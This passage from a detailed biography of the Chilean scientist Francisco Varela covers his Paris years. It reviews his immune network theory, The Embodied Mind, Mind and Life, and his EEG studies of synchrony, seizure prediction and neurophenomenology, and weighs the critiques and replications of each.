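Varela and Singer (1987) recorded from single cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus of cats. This structure receives many fibres back from the cortex, although textbooks described it as a relay that passes signals from the eyes to the cortex. Each of its cells responds mainly to one eye. The response weakened when the other eye saw a conflicting pattern, and this effect depended on an intact visual cortex. Activity in the cortex was therefore changing the signal at an earlier stage of the pathway, much as Varela's idea of operational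 closure would suggest.

In 1996, Sidney Lehky and John Maunsell found no rivalry in the same structure in alert monkeys, but in 2005 two teams scanning human volunteers found that its activity did follow what the volunteers saw.

### Paris and the CNRS

Varela moved to Paris in 1986. According to Thompson, he came to set up a laboratory on the neurophysiology of vision. Until 1991 he held a chair in cognitive science and epistemology at CREA, the École Polytechnique's research centre on applied epistemology. The Fondation de France paid for the chair. He was also an associate professor at the Institut des Neurosciences, which the University of Paris VI ran with the CNRS, France's national research agency.

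In 1988 the CNRS made him a director of research, a rank he kept until his death. Some biographical notes wrongly give his title as "director of the CNRS". *Directeur de recherche* is a senior grade, roughly equivalent to full professor, held by thousands of CNRS researchers. Observer Web lists him as DR1, the middle of the grade's three levels.

### The immune system again

In Paris, Varela resumed his work on the immune system with Antonio Coutinho, a Portuguese immunologist at the Pasteur Institute. Coutinho had read the 1978 paper by Vaz and Varela before publication and rejected its main claim. In *A walk with Francisco Varela from first- to second-generation networks* (2003), Coutinho still held that immune systems distinguish self from non-self, arguing that they would not have evolved if they could not keep out harmful microbes. He also thought Varela had treated the network as separate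 from the body, as if an antibody could distinguish another antibody from an ordinary blood protein. The two became friends and did much of their work in a café on Saturday mornings. John Stewart, a geneticist, joined them and built many of the models.

Their claim was that the immune system regulates itself through a network that includes the body's own molecules. Earlier models had treated antibodies as if they floated free of the cells that make them. Varela, Coutinho and Stewart added these cells, the B cells. In outline, if $f_i$ is the amount of antibody $i$, $b_i$ the number of B cells that make it and $m_{ij}$ the strength with which antibodies $i$ and $j$ bind, then

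$$\sigma_i=\sum_j m_{ij}f_j,$$

$$\frac{db_i}{dt}=k_1\,\mathrm{Prol}(\sigma_i)\,b_i-k_2b_i+k_3, \qquad \frac{df_i}{dt}=k_4\,\mathrm{Mat}(\sigma_i)\,b_i-k_5\,\sigma_i f_i-k_6f_i.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the total binding a B cell encounters. The functions $\mathrm{Prol}$ (multiplication) and $\mathrm{Mat}$ (maturing to secrete antibody) both rise and then fall as binding increases. With very little or very much binding, the cell dies. Between these extremes, as binding increases, it first only survives, then secretes antibody, then multiplies instead. The constant $k_3$ stands for new cells from the bone marrow. These usually carry receptors the body has not made before, so a realistic model must keep adding new equations as it runs. Varela and his colleagues called this process metadynamics.

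The evidence came from natural antibodies, which healthy animals have even without contact with foreign substances. Coutinho's laboratory found that many of them bind the body's own molecules. The level of a particular natural antibody rose and fell about tenfold over time, while the total stayed steady. Injecting less than a millionth of a gram of one antibody changed the levels of others that bind to it, which is good evidence that some network exists. The group thought that the fluctuations were chaotic in healthy people and became cyclic or merely noisy in people with autoimmune disease. This idea excited Varela most, but Coutinho concedes that they could not draw enough blood samples to establish it.

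In 1991 Varela and Coutinho proposed "second generation" networks. They argued that only the 10–15 per cent of lymphocytes that are already active belong to the network, which maintains tolerance of the body's own tissues. The resting majority respond to infection one clone at a time, as in Burnet's theory of clonal selection. This was a large retreat from the 1978 position, and it removed the earlier theory's difficulty with vaccination.

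Neither camp liked the compromise. Jerne thought it spoiled the beauty of a single integrated system, and supporters of clonal selection saw no need for a network. Varela and Coutinho also failed to show that the network affected anything in the body outside the immune system. Coutinho thinks this impasse and new methods for recording from the whole brain drew Varela away from immunology. The work never entered the mainstream, and Vaz (2011) calls it "mostly unrecognized". He also faults Varela for neglecting tolerance to food proteins, which the two had once studied together. In a later commentary, also called *Self and Non-Sense*, Stewart admits that as the models grew more complicated, they obscured the clear contrast with traditional immunology that had attracted him.

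The theory's idea of active tolerance has held up. Immunologists now accept that some self-reactive cells protect the body by restraining others, and the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine went to three scientists who discovered how these regulatory T cells work. Coutinho sees such cells as support for the second-generation theory. However, they don't support the antibody network that was supposed to produce active tolerance, and the original models left out T cells.

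Varela's public statements went further than his data. In *The Emergent Self* he says that mice raised without outside challenges have normal immune systems, but much of the immune tissue in the gut of germ-free mice is underdeveloped. He also describes AIDS as a self-sustaining breakdown of the immune network and says that vaccines are not the answer. Uninfected cells do die in large numbers in AIDS, but drugs that stop the virus from copying itself allow most patients' immune systems to recover substantially, which would be surprising if the breakdown no longer depended on the virus.

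### Writing *The Embodied Mind*

Varela's best-known book, *The Embodied Mind*, also began before he moved to Paris. According to the acknowledgements in its new Spanish edition, *De cuerpo presente* (Varela, Thompson and Rosch, 2026), it grew out of summer courses he taught in the late 1970s at the Naropa Institute, Trungpa's Buddhist college in Boulder. A 1979 conference of Buddhist scholars and cognitive scientists went badly, and the organisers mainly learned from it how not to run such a meeting.

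Thompson, by then a doctoral student in philosophy at Toronto, joined Varela in Paris in the summer of 1986, and they completed a first draft of their book. At Varela's suggestion, Thompson wrote his dissertation on colour vision. He worked on it in Varela's laboratory while the two continued with the book until 1989. That autumn Eleanor Rosch, a Berkeley psychologist known for her research on how people form categories, became the third author. MIT Press published the book in 1991.

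Varela, Thompson and Rosch divided cognitive science into cognitivism, connectionism and their own approach, which they called enaction. Connectionists replace the cognitivists' symbols with networks of simple units, whose overall patterns emerge from local connections. Varela, Thompson and Rosch considered this an improvement but thought that most connectionists still assumed a ready-made world for the network to match. In the enactive view, perception is action guided by the senses, and an organism's habits of sensing and moving shape what counts as an object for it.

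*The Embodied Mind* also argued that cognitive science was at odds with everyday experience, because it had found many separate processes in the mind but no central self, yet people go on living as if they had one. Varela, Thompson and Rosch thought Western phenomenology had become commentary on texts, so they turned to Buddhist meditation for a disciplined way of examining experience. Thompson now considers this exchange between science and experience the book's lasting contribution.

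### The argument from colour

Colour was the worked example, and the argument has three steps.

1. **Colour is not simply in the light.** A white page looks white at noon and by candlelight, though the light reaching the eye is very different. A grey patch can look greenish on a red background and reddish on a green one.
2. **It is not simply in the surface either.** Surfaces with quite different reflectances can look the same. People also find that red and green exclude each other, so that nothing looks reddish green, and physics has no matching opposition between reflectances. This structure comes from the way the nervous system compares the signals from the cones.
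3. **Colour is not a private invention of the brain.** Bees see ultraviolet, and flowers have evolved ultraviolet patterns that attract them. The flowers' colours and the bees' vision have shaped each other, so neither came ready-made.

Varela, Thompson and Rosch concluded that colours belong to a shared history of animal and environment. The first two steps of their argument are strong, and the work on pigeons further supports the second. But a realist about colour can accept all three steps and say that each species detects a different set of real properties. Colour is also an unusually favourable case for their view. Whether a branch will bear a monkey's weight, for example, depends partly on the monkey, but much less on how the monkey sees.

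### Reform or revolution?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett read drafts of the book and spent three months with Varela at CREA in 1990, writing much of *Consciousness Explained* there. In a 1993 review in the *American Journal of Psychology*, he sympathized with many of the book's points but doubted that they required such a complete break with existing cognitive science. He made the same complaint in *The Emergent Self*, calling himself a reformer and Varela a revolutionary who has to make the old views "too wrong". He also wanted Varela to delete the references to Buddhism because he thought the scientific ideas did not come from it. The argument from colour needs no Buddhist premise, but the book grew out of attempts at a dialogue with Buddhists, and its treatment of the self makes little sense without those references.

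Piccinini raised a related objection in his online exchange with Thompson, who had contrasted the old picture of the brain as a stimulus-driven, sequential computer with today's picture of self-organising, parallel activity. Piccinini called this a false contrast, because one system can be a computer and have all these properties, some at one level of description and some at another. Thompson replied that he was describing how early cognitive scientists had seen the brain, and that computers need not be stimulus-driven. By that term he meant activity locked to a stimulus, unlike the brain's constant spontaneous activity. He also distinguished between using computation to analyse the brain and claiming that the brain computes. Piccinini has the stronger argument on the principle, because self-organisation does not rule out computation. The book's case works against the narrower view that perception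 is symbol-processing.

A revised edition appeared in January 2017 with a foreword by Jon Kabat-Zinn and new introductions by Thompson and Rosch. The text is unchanged apart from minor corrections, although Thompson says the book has shortcomings that its successors need to avoid.

### Artificial intelligence and artificial life

Varela was blunter about computers than Thompson. In *The Emergent Self* he argues that an information-processing system needs clearly defined inputs, and that the nervous system has none because its own activity determines what matters to it. He concludes that the brain cannot be understood as a computer "in any interesting sense". His argument applies better to the symbolic programs of the 1970s than to later neural networks, which learn which features of an image matter. These networks also recognise objects without having a living body, which is a difficulty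 for the view that perception requires one.

He was more hopeful about artificial life, the attempt to understand living things by building them in software, robots or chemicals. He and Paul Bourgine organised the first European conference on the subject in Paris in December 1991. Varela and Hugues Bersini turned the immune models into a computer method for solving problems. In this method, a new candidate solution joins the pool only if it resembles successful ones already there, much as a new B cell survives only if the network binds it.

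In *Patterns of Life* (1997), which began as a lecture at the second of these conferences, Varela says that simulations can help biology but cannot recreate life, because an organism's identity depends on its body and its history. Chemistry looked more promising to him. In 1989 he and the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi had proposed reverse micelles, tiny water droplets in oil coated with soap-like molecules, as a minimal autopoietic system. Luisi's group later made droplets in which a reaction produced more of these molecules.

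Christopher Langton, who gave artificial life its name, doubted that the theory added anything. In his comment in *The Emergent Self*, he reports a friend's observation that one could replace "autopoietic system" with "living system" throughout a paper by Varela without changing its meaning. That is a fair criticism of some of the writing. But the droplets show that the definition has some use, since a chemist can check whether a given droplet makes its own boundary.

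### The start of Mind and Life

During these years Varela also extended his dialogue with Buddhism to the Dalai Lama. They first met at a symposium in Alpbach, Austria. Luisi dates the meeting to 1983 in an account on the Dalai Lama's website, while Fundación Futuro gives 1985 and mistakenly places Alpbach in Switzerland. Luisi's date is more reliable because he was there.

Varela and Adam Engle, an American lawyer and entrepreneur, organised the first dialogue, held in October 1987 in Dharamsala, the Dalai Lama's home in India. According to the Mind & Life Institute, five scientists talked with the Dalai Lama for seven days about perception, memory, brain development, causality and karma. Varela and Jeremy Hayward edited the conversations as *Gentle Bridges* (1992).

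The first Mind & Life dialogue took place in 1987, so Palacios and Bacigalupo give too late a date when they say that the Dalai Lama asked Varela to assemble the group in the 1990s. Mind & Life Europe's *History* says that the two organisers and the Dalai Lama formed the institute in 1987, but the formal institute must have come later, because the Mind & Life Institute writes that nobody at the first dialogue knew an organisation would come of it. The dialogues have continued since Varela's death, and Dharamsala hosted the thirty-ninth in October 2025.

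## Brain research at the Salpêtrière, last years and honours, 1992–2001

Varela spent his last decade studying the electrical activity of human brains at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. He worked in its laboratory of cognitive neuroscience and brain imaging, a CNRS unit known by its French initials as LENA. He also continued to teach at CREA, and in 1992 he was a guest professor at the federal polytechnic in Zurich.

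It is unclear when he joined LENA. The curriculum vitae on Observer Web does not list the move, probably because a CNRS researcher can change laboratories without changing posts. Palacios and Bacigalupo date his turn to experiments on human consciousness to the mid-1990s, and in 1997 he published a paper on epilepsy with two of the laboratory's members, so he had probably joined by then. Le Van Quyen, Navarro and colleagues (2003) write in *Toward a Neurodynamical Understanding of Ictogenesis* that he headed its Neurodynamics Group. Fundación Futuro describes him as one of the heads of the whole laboratory, but members of his own group are more likely to have known his position.

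Jacques Martinerie and Michel Le Van Quyen worked with Varela mainly on epilepsy, and Eugenio Rodriguez and Jean-Philippe Lachaux mainly on perception. Bernard Renault co-wrote the best-known paper on each subject. Antoine Lutz, Varela's doctoral student, combined brain recordings with people's descriptions of their experience.

### Measuring phase synchrony

Different regions of the brain respond to different features of a scene, yet a person sees the scene as a whole. Varela thought that distant groups of neurons link up temporarily by oscillating in step. Much of the work concerned fast "gamma" rhythms of roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second, although some researchers start the range at 20.

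Two rhythms are in phase synchrony when the timing relation between them stays steady. They need not peak at the same moment or be equally strong. The older measure, coherence, mixes timing with strength, so in 1999 Lachaux, Rodriguez, Martinerie and Varela published a method that isolates the timing. The experimenter repeats a stimulus $N$ times and uses a short wave-shaped filter, a wavelet, to find the phase $\phi$ of a chosen rhythm at two electrodes on each trial. The phase-locking value is then

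$$\mathrm{PLV}=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\,i(\phi_{1,n}-\phi_{2,n})}\right|.$$

Each trial contributes an arrow of length 1, whose direction is the phase difference. The average of the arrows has length 1 if they all point the same way, and close to 0 if they point in all directions. 100 trials of two unrelated rhythms still give a length of about 0.09 on average, so researchers need to compare the result with shuffled data.

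Scalp recordings add two difficulties. The skull spreads the signal, so activity from a single source can reach two electrodes and look like synchrony between two brain areas. Each electrode also measures voltage relative to a reference point, such as the nose, and any activity at the reference appears in every channel.

### The Mooney faces

A Mooney face is a picture made only of black and white patches. Most people see a face in it when it is upright, but usually see a meaningless pattern when it is upside down. Rodriguez, Varela and four colleagues used these pictures in "Perception's Shadow", which *Nature* published in volume 397. Thompson's obituary dates the paper to 1998, but that volume appeared in early 1999.

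The blog article *Synchrony and "Perception's Shadow"* (2006) gives the number of participants as ten. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and pressed a button to report whether it was a face. The analysis compared upright pictures that people saw as faces with inverted ones that they did not. Rhythms between 20 and 60 hertz grew stronger in both cases, peaking after about 230 milliseconds. But synchrony between electrodes rose only when people saw a face, with a peak at 200–260 milliseconds. The rhythms then fell out of step, and a second period of synchrony came around the button press in both conditions. Rodriguez and his colleagues interpreted the first period of synchrony as the binding of the patches into a face. They thought the neurons then had to disengage before a new group could form to control the movement.

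Trujillo, Peterson and colleagues (2004), in *EEG phase synchrony differences across visual perception conditions*, repeated the experiment with twelve students and added scrambled faces. They reproduced the Paris group's result when they used its criteria. Those criteria selected the frequency at which upright faces produced the strongest response, which biased the comparison in favour of upright faces. Small eye movements had also contaminated the reference electrode on the nose to different degrees in different conditions. Trujillo and colleagues therefore chose a frequency separately for each condition and converted the data to a form that does not depend on the reference. The difference in synchrony disappeared, and all three kinds of picture produced plenty of synchrony.

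This makes sense because someone looking at an inverted Mooney face still sees a pattern. The conversion emphasises local activity and may hide some genuine long-distance synchrony, so the replication does not rule out an effect of seeing a face. It does show that the published difference depended on choices in the analysis.

Later work broadened the doubts. In 2007 Emma Whitham and colleagues temporarily paralysed awake volunteers, and most of the scalp signal above about 20 hertz vanished, which means it had come from muscle. In 2008 Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues traced a common gamma response to tiny involuntary eye movements. These become rarer just after a picture appears and more frequent again 200–300 milliseconds later, about when the Paris group had found its peak. *To Perceive or Not Perceive*, a later study in which the moment of recognition varied, again found more gamma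 activity when people recognised an object, but called the relation between gamma synchrony and perception "still controversial". The 1999 experiment is remembered more for its method and question than as evidence that synchrony binds the features of a face into a whole.

### Can seizures be predicted?

Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes inside the brain for several days so that surgeons can find where their seizures start. The signals recorded this way do not pass through the skull, and Varela's group searched them for warning signs that a doctor reading the traces could not see.

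Relias Media's *Epileptic Seizures Can be Anticipated by Non-Linear Analysis* summarises the first major study, which Martinerie, Varela and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 1998. They analysed 19 seizures in 11 patients, using the four electrodes nearest the place where each seizure began. The present and recent voltages at these electrodes define a point in an abstract space, and the point moves as the brain's activity changes. The group calculated how densely the points cluster, which in outline is

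$$C(r)=\text{the share of pairs of points less than a distance } r \text{ apart}.$$

In 17 of the 19 seizures this density dropped abruptly between two and six minutes before the seizure started.

The group then compared each stretch of a recording with an early stretch from the same patient. Le Van Quyen and colleagues reported that this method anticipated seizures by an average of 5.5 minutes in 13 patients. Using ordinary scalp electrodes, they anticipated 25 of 26 seizures, by an average of seven minutes. They also measured phase synchrony in eight patients whose seizures began in the outer cortex. Rhythms of 10–25 hertz became less synchronized near the source before 77 per cent of the seizures, sometimes hours ahead. They suggested that neurons around the source lose contact with the rest of the brain, leaving them available for the seizure to recruit.

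Two objections proved serious, the first of them mathematical. If every voltage doubles, the distances between points double too, so fewer pairs lie within $r$ and $C(r)$ falls, although the pattern of activity is the same. McSharry, Smith and Tarassenko (2002), in *Comparison of predictability of epileptic seizures by a linear and a nonlinear method*, found that the drop in density may only reflect greater variance (bigger swings in voltage), which anyone can measure without a theory of complex systems. They also made this case in *Nature Medicine*, in *Prediction of epileptic seizures: are nonlinear methods relevant?* (2003).

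The other objection is that the group knew when the seizures came. A useful alarm must also stay silent when no seizure is coming, which short recordings that end in a seizure cannot test. In the study of 13 patients, the group set the alarm threshold on the same data to avoid false alarms. It also chose seizures during which the patient's alertness was stable, although falling asleep was an obvious possible cause of false alarms. Le Van Quyen and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence came mainly from "retrospective studies in selected patients" and called for longer recordings.

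In a 2007 review, Florian Mormann and colleagues wrote that other researchers had failed to reproduce many of the early successes on long, unselected recordings, and that it remained an open question whether any method could predict seizures. Two of Mormann's co-authors, Klaus Lehnertz and Christian Elger, had themselves reported results like Martinerie's in 1998.

Prospects for predicting seizures have since improved through different methods. In 2013 an Australian team led by Mark Cook reported a trial of an implanted warning device in 15 people, and it worked better than chance for some. Later recordings lasting months or years showed that many people's seizures follow cycles of days or weeks. By 2025 most researchers had turned from predicting the minute of a seizure to forecasting its risk over hours or days, but no warning device was in routine use. Varela's group helped make seizure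 prediction a serious research topic, but the signal it reported in 1998 has not become a clinical test.

### Neurophenomenology

In 1996 Varela published "Neurophenomenology: A Methodological Remedy for the Hard Problem". The hard problem, which the philosopher David Chalmers had recently named, is why physical processes in the brain should give rise to experience at all. Varela thought another theory of the brain would not help, because every such theory describes consciousness from outside. "Only putting human life back in will erase that absence," he wrote, in a passage that Thompson quotes.

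In practice this meant training people to observe their experience and using their reports to analyse brain recordings. The recordings might then lead people to notice things they had missed and revise their descriptions. Varela called this relation "reciprocal constraints". He admitted that the West had almost no tradition of examining experience in this way and that researchers would have to build one.

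In *Neurophenomenology*, Lutz and Thompson (2003) explain the training, which draws on Husserl's phenomenology and Buddhist meditation. A person first suspends beliefs about what is happening, then turns attention from the thing perceived to the act of perceiving it, and waits without searching for anything specific. After many repetitions, some features of the experience prove stable, and the person describes them, usually with the help of an interviewer who asks open questions.

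Epilepsy was a natural subject for this approach. Le Van Quyen and colleagues cite a survey of 562 patients in which about half had noticed symptoms such as irritability or headache before at least some of their seizures. In 2002 Le Van Quyen and Claire Petitmengin proposed studying such feelings alongside the changes in the recordings.

### Ready and unready

The fullest test during Varela's lifetime was an experiment with Lutz and Martinerie, published in 2002. Four people looked at a pattern of random dots for seven seconds. The pattern then changed so that each eye saw a slightly different version, and a three-dimensional shape emerged as the brain fused the two. The participants pressed a button as soon as they saw the whole shape, then briefly described the experience.

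They had worked out their own categories during training, and the experimenters sorted the trials into three main groups:

- **Steady readiness:** the person felt present and prepared, and the shape came as no surprise.
- **Fragmented readiness:** the person had tried to be ready but was tired or slightly distracted.
- **Unreadiness:** the shape interrupted a memory, plan or fantasy. Two participants drifted into this state, and the other two brought it on deliberately.

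Lutz then analysed the brain recordings separately for each group. When one participant was steadily ready, signals from electrodes at the front of the head synchronised early and the average reaction time was 300 milliseconds. When the same person was unready, no stable pattern appeared beforehand and the reaction took 600 milliseconds. On prepared trials, gamma activity from 30 to 70 hertz increased in all four people before the shape appeared. The detailed patterns of synchrony differed widely between people but stayed stable in each person over several days.

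Lutz found some order in the variation between trials, which most experiments average out as noise. But the design doesn't show how much the training contributed. The participants gave their descriptions after pressing the button, so a slow reaction might have led them to report being unready. Sorting the trials by reaction time, or asking for a simple rating of attention from one to five, might have revealed the same patterns. The experiment also needed a comparison with untrained people. Muscle activity is especially likely to contaminate gamma recordings from the front of the head, so some of the increase could have come from participants tensing their foreheads as they concentrated.

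### Do the reports close the gap?

The main objection is that matching reports to rhythms does not explain why those rhythms come with any experience. This would be true even if frontal synchrony accompanied the feeling of readiness in every person on every trial.

Lutz and Thompson reply by separating two problems. The hard problem is metaphysical, and they say neurophenomenology does not try to solve it on its own terms, because it rejects the division into "mental" and "physical" that creates the problem. They use "explanatory gap" for the practical problem of relating descriptions of experience to descriptions of the brain. They want to bridge this gap by making both kinds of description more exact, but do not claim to have done so yet. Thompson later proposed asking how a living body can also be a feeling body, since "living" already belongs to both sides of the question.

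The reply makes the programme easier to defend but more modest than Varela made it sound in his title, where he promised a remedy for the hard problem. Thompson's new wording does not remove the problem either, because one can still ask why a living body should feel anything. But as a research method, neurophenomenology does not depend on solving the hard problem.

A more practical worry is that the reports may be inaccurate. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people often give wrong reasons for their own behaviour. Lutz and Thompson answer that this finding applies to claims about causes, whereas phenomenology only describes experience. The distinction is useful but hard to keep to. On unready trials, their own participants said they had seen the shape only because their eyes happened to be in the right position, which is a claim about a cause.

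### The brainweb

In April 2001 *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* published "The Brainweb", a review by Varela, Lachaux, Rodriguez and Martinerie. According to *Francisco J. Varela (1946-2001)*, the review argues that a unified moment of thought or perception depends on large-scale integration across the brain. It suggests that the most plausible mechanism is the formation of temporary links between regions through synchrony at several frequencies at once. No single region controls the process, and the links matter more than the activity of any one part, much as in the networks of molecules and antibodies that Varela had described earlier.

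Varela and his co-authors admitted that the evidence was almost all correlational, so synchrony might produce a unified perception or might be a by-product of brain regions working together. The one direct test they could cite was in honeybees. When a drug disrupted synchrony among the bees' smell neurons without changing their firing rates, the bees could no longer tell similar odours apart. Nobody had done an equivalent experiment in a vertebrate.

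In the same period, Varela and Thompson argued that consciousness depends on the regulation of the body, the loop between sensing and moving, and dealings with other people, as well as on the brain. The LENA experiments could not test this wider claim, because they recorded only from the heads of people sitting still.

### The last years

Varela had hepatitis C from the early 1990s and received a liver transplant in 1998. "Intimate Distances: Fragments for a Phenomenology of Organ Transplantation" (2001) applies his method of describing experience to his own illness. The transplant was also relevant to his work in immunology, in which he had argued that the immune system maintains the body's identity rather than attacking what is foreign. He now depended on drugs that kept his immune system from rejecting another person's liver.

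In 1999 he joined a Chilean government commission for the Millennium Initiative, a programme with the World Bank to fund scientific research. About six months before his death he gave his last public lecture in Chile, "Brain and Consciousness", to a full hall. According to Palacios and Bacigalupo, he also launched his last book, *El fenómeno de la vida*, on that visit. Their reference list dates the book to 2002, after his death, so the edition listed cannot be the first if he launched the book himself.

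The ninth Mind and Life meeting took place in Madison, Wisconsin, on 21 and 22 May 2001. Richard Davidson, a neuroscientist who studies emotion, directed it, and its subject was laboratory research on meditation, which Varela had wanted for years. He was due to present his recordings on the second morning but was too ill to travel. Lutz spoke in his place while Varela watched from his Paris apartment by webcam, and the Dalai Lama said goodbye to him over the link. Varela died on 28 May, aged 54 (Fundación Futuro says 55). Tricycle reports that he died of liver cancer, which hepatitis C can cause.

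Lutz moved to Davidson's laboratory. In 2004 he and Davidson reported unusually strong gamma synchrony during meditation in eight long-term Buddhist practitioners, compared with ten beginners. The paper did much to establish the brain science of meditation, although the doubts about muscle activity contaminating gamma recordings apply to it as well.

### Fellowships, prizes and medals

| Date | Honour | Awarding body |
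|---|---|---|
| 1968–1970 | Paul Mazur Fellowship for graduate study | Harvard University |
| 1968–1970 | Travel fellowship | Fulbright Program |
| 1976–1978 | Award in the neurosciences | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation |
| 1983 | Fellowship | John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation |
| 1984 | Fellowship | Alexander von Humboldt Foundation |
| 1986 | "Manuel Noriega" Inter-American Science Prize, for biology | Organization of American States |
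| 1999 (year uncertain) | Presidential medal for contributions to science and culture | Presidency of Italy |
| 1999 (unconfirmed) | Gold medal | French Senate |

The 1986 prize commemorates Manuel Noriega Morales, a Guatemalan economist, and has nothing to do with the Panamanian dictator.

The Italian medal is well established, since both Varela's curriculum vitae and Fundación Futuro list it, but only Fundación Futuro gives a year. Only Fundación Futuro lists the French medal. Varela's curriculum vitae may omit it because he hadn't updated the document, but the Italian medal, supposedly from the same year, is included. Fundación Futuro also makes mistakes about his age and career, so the French medal needs confirmation from the Senate's records.
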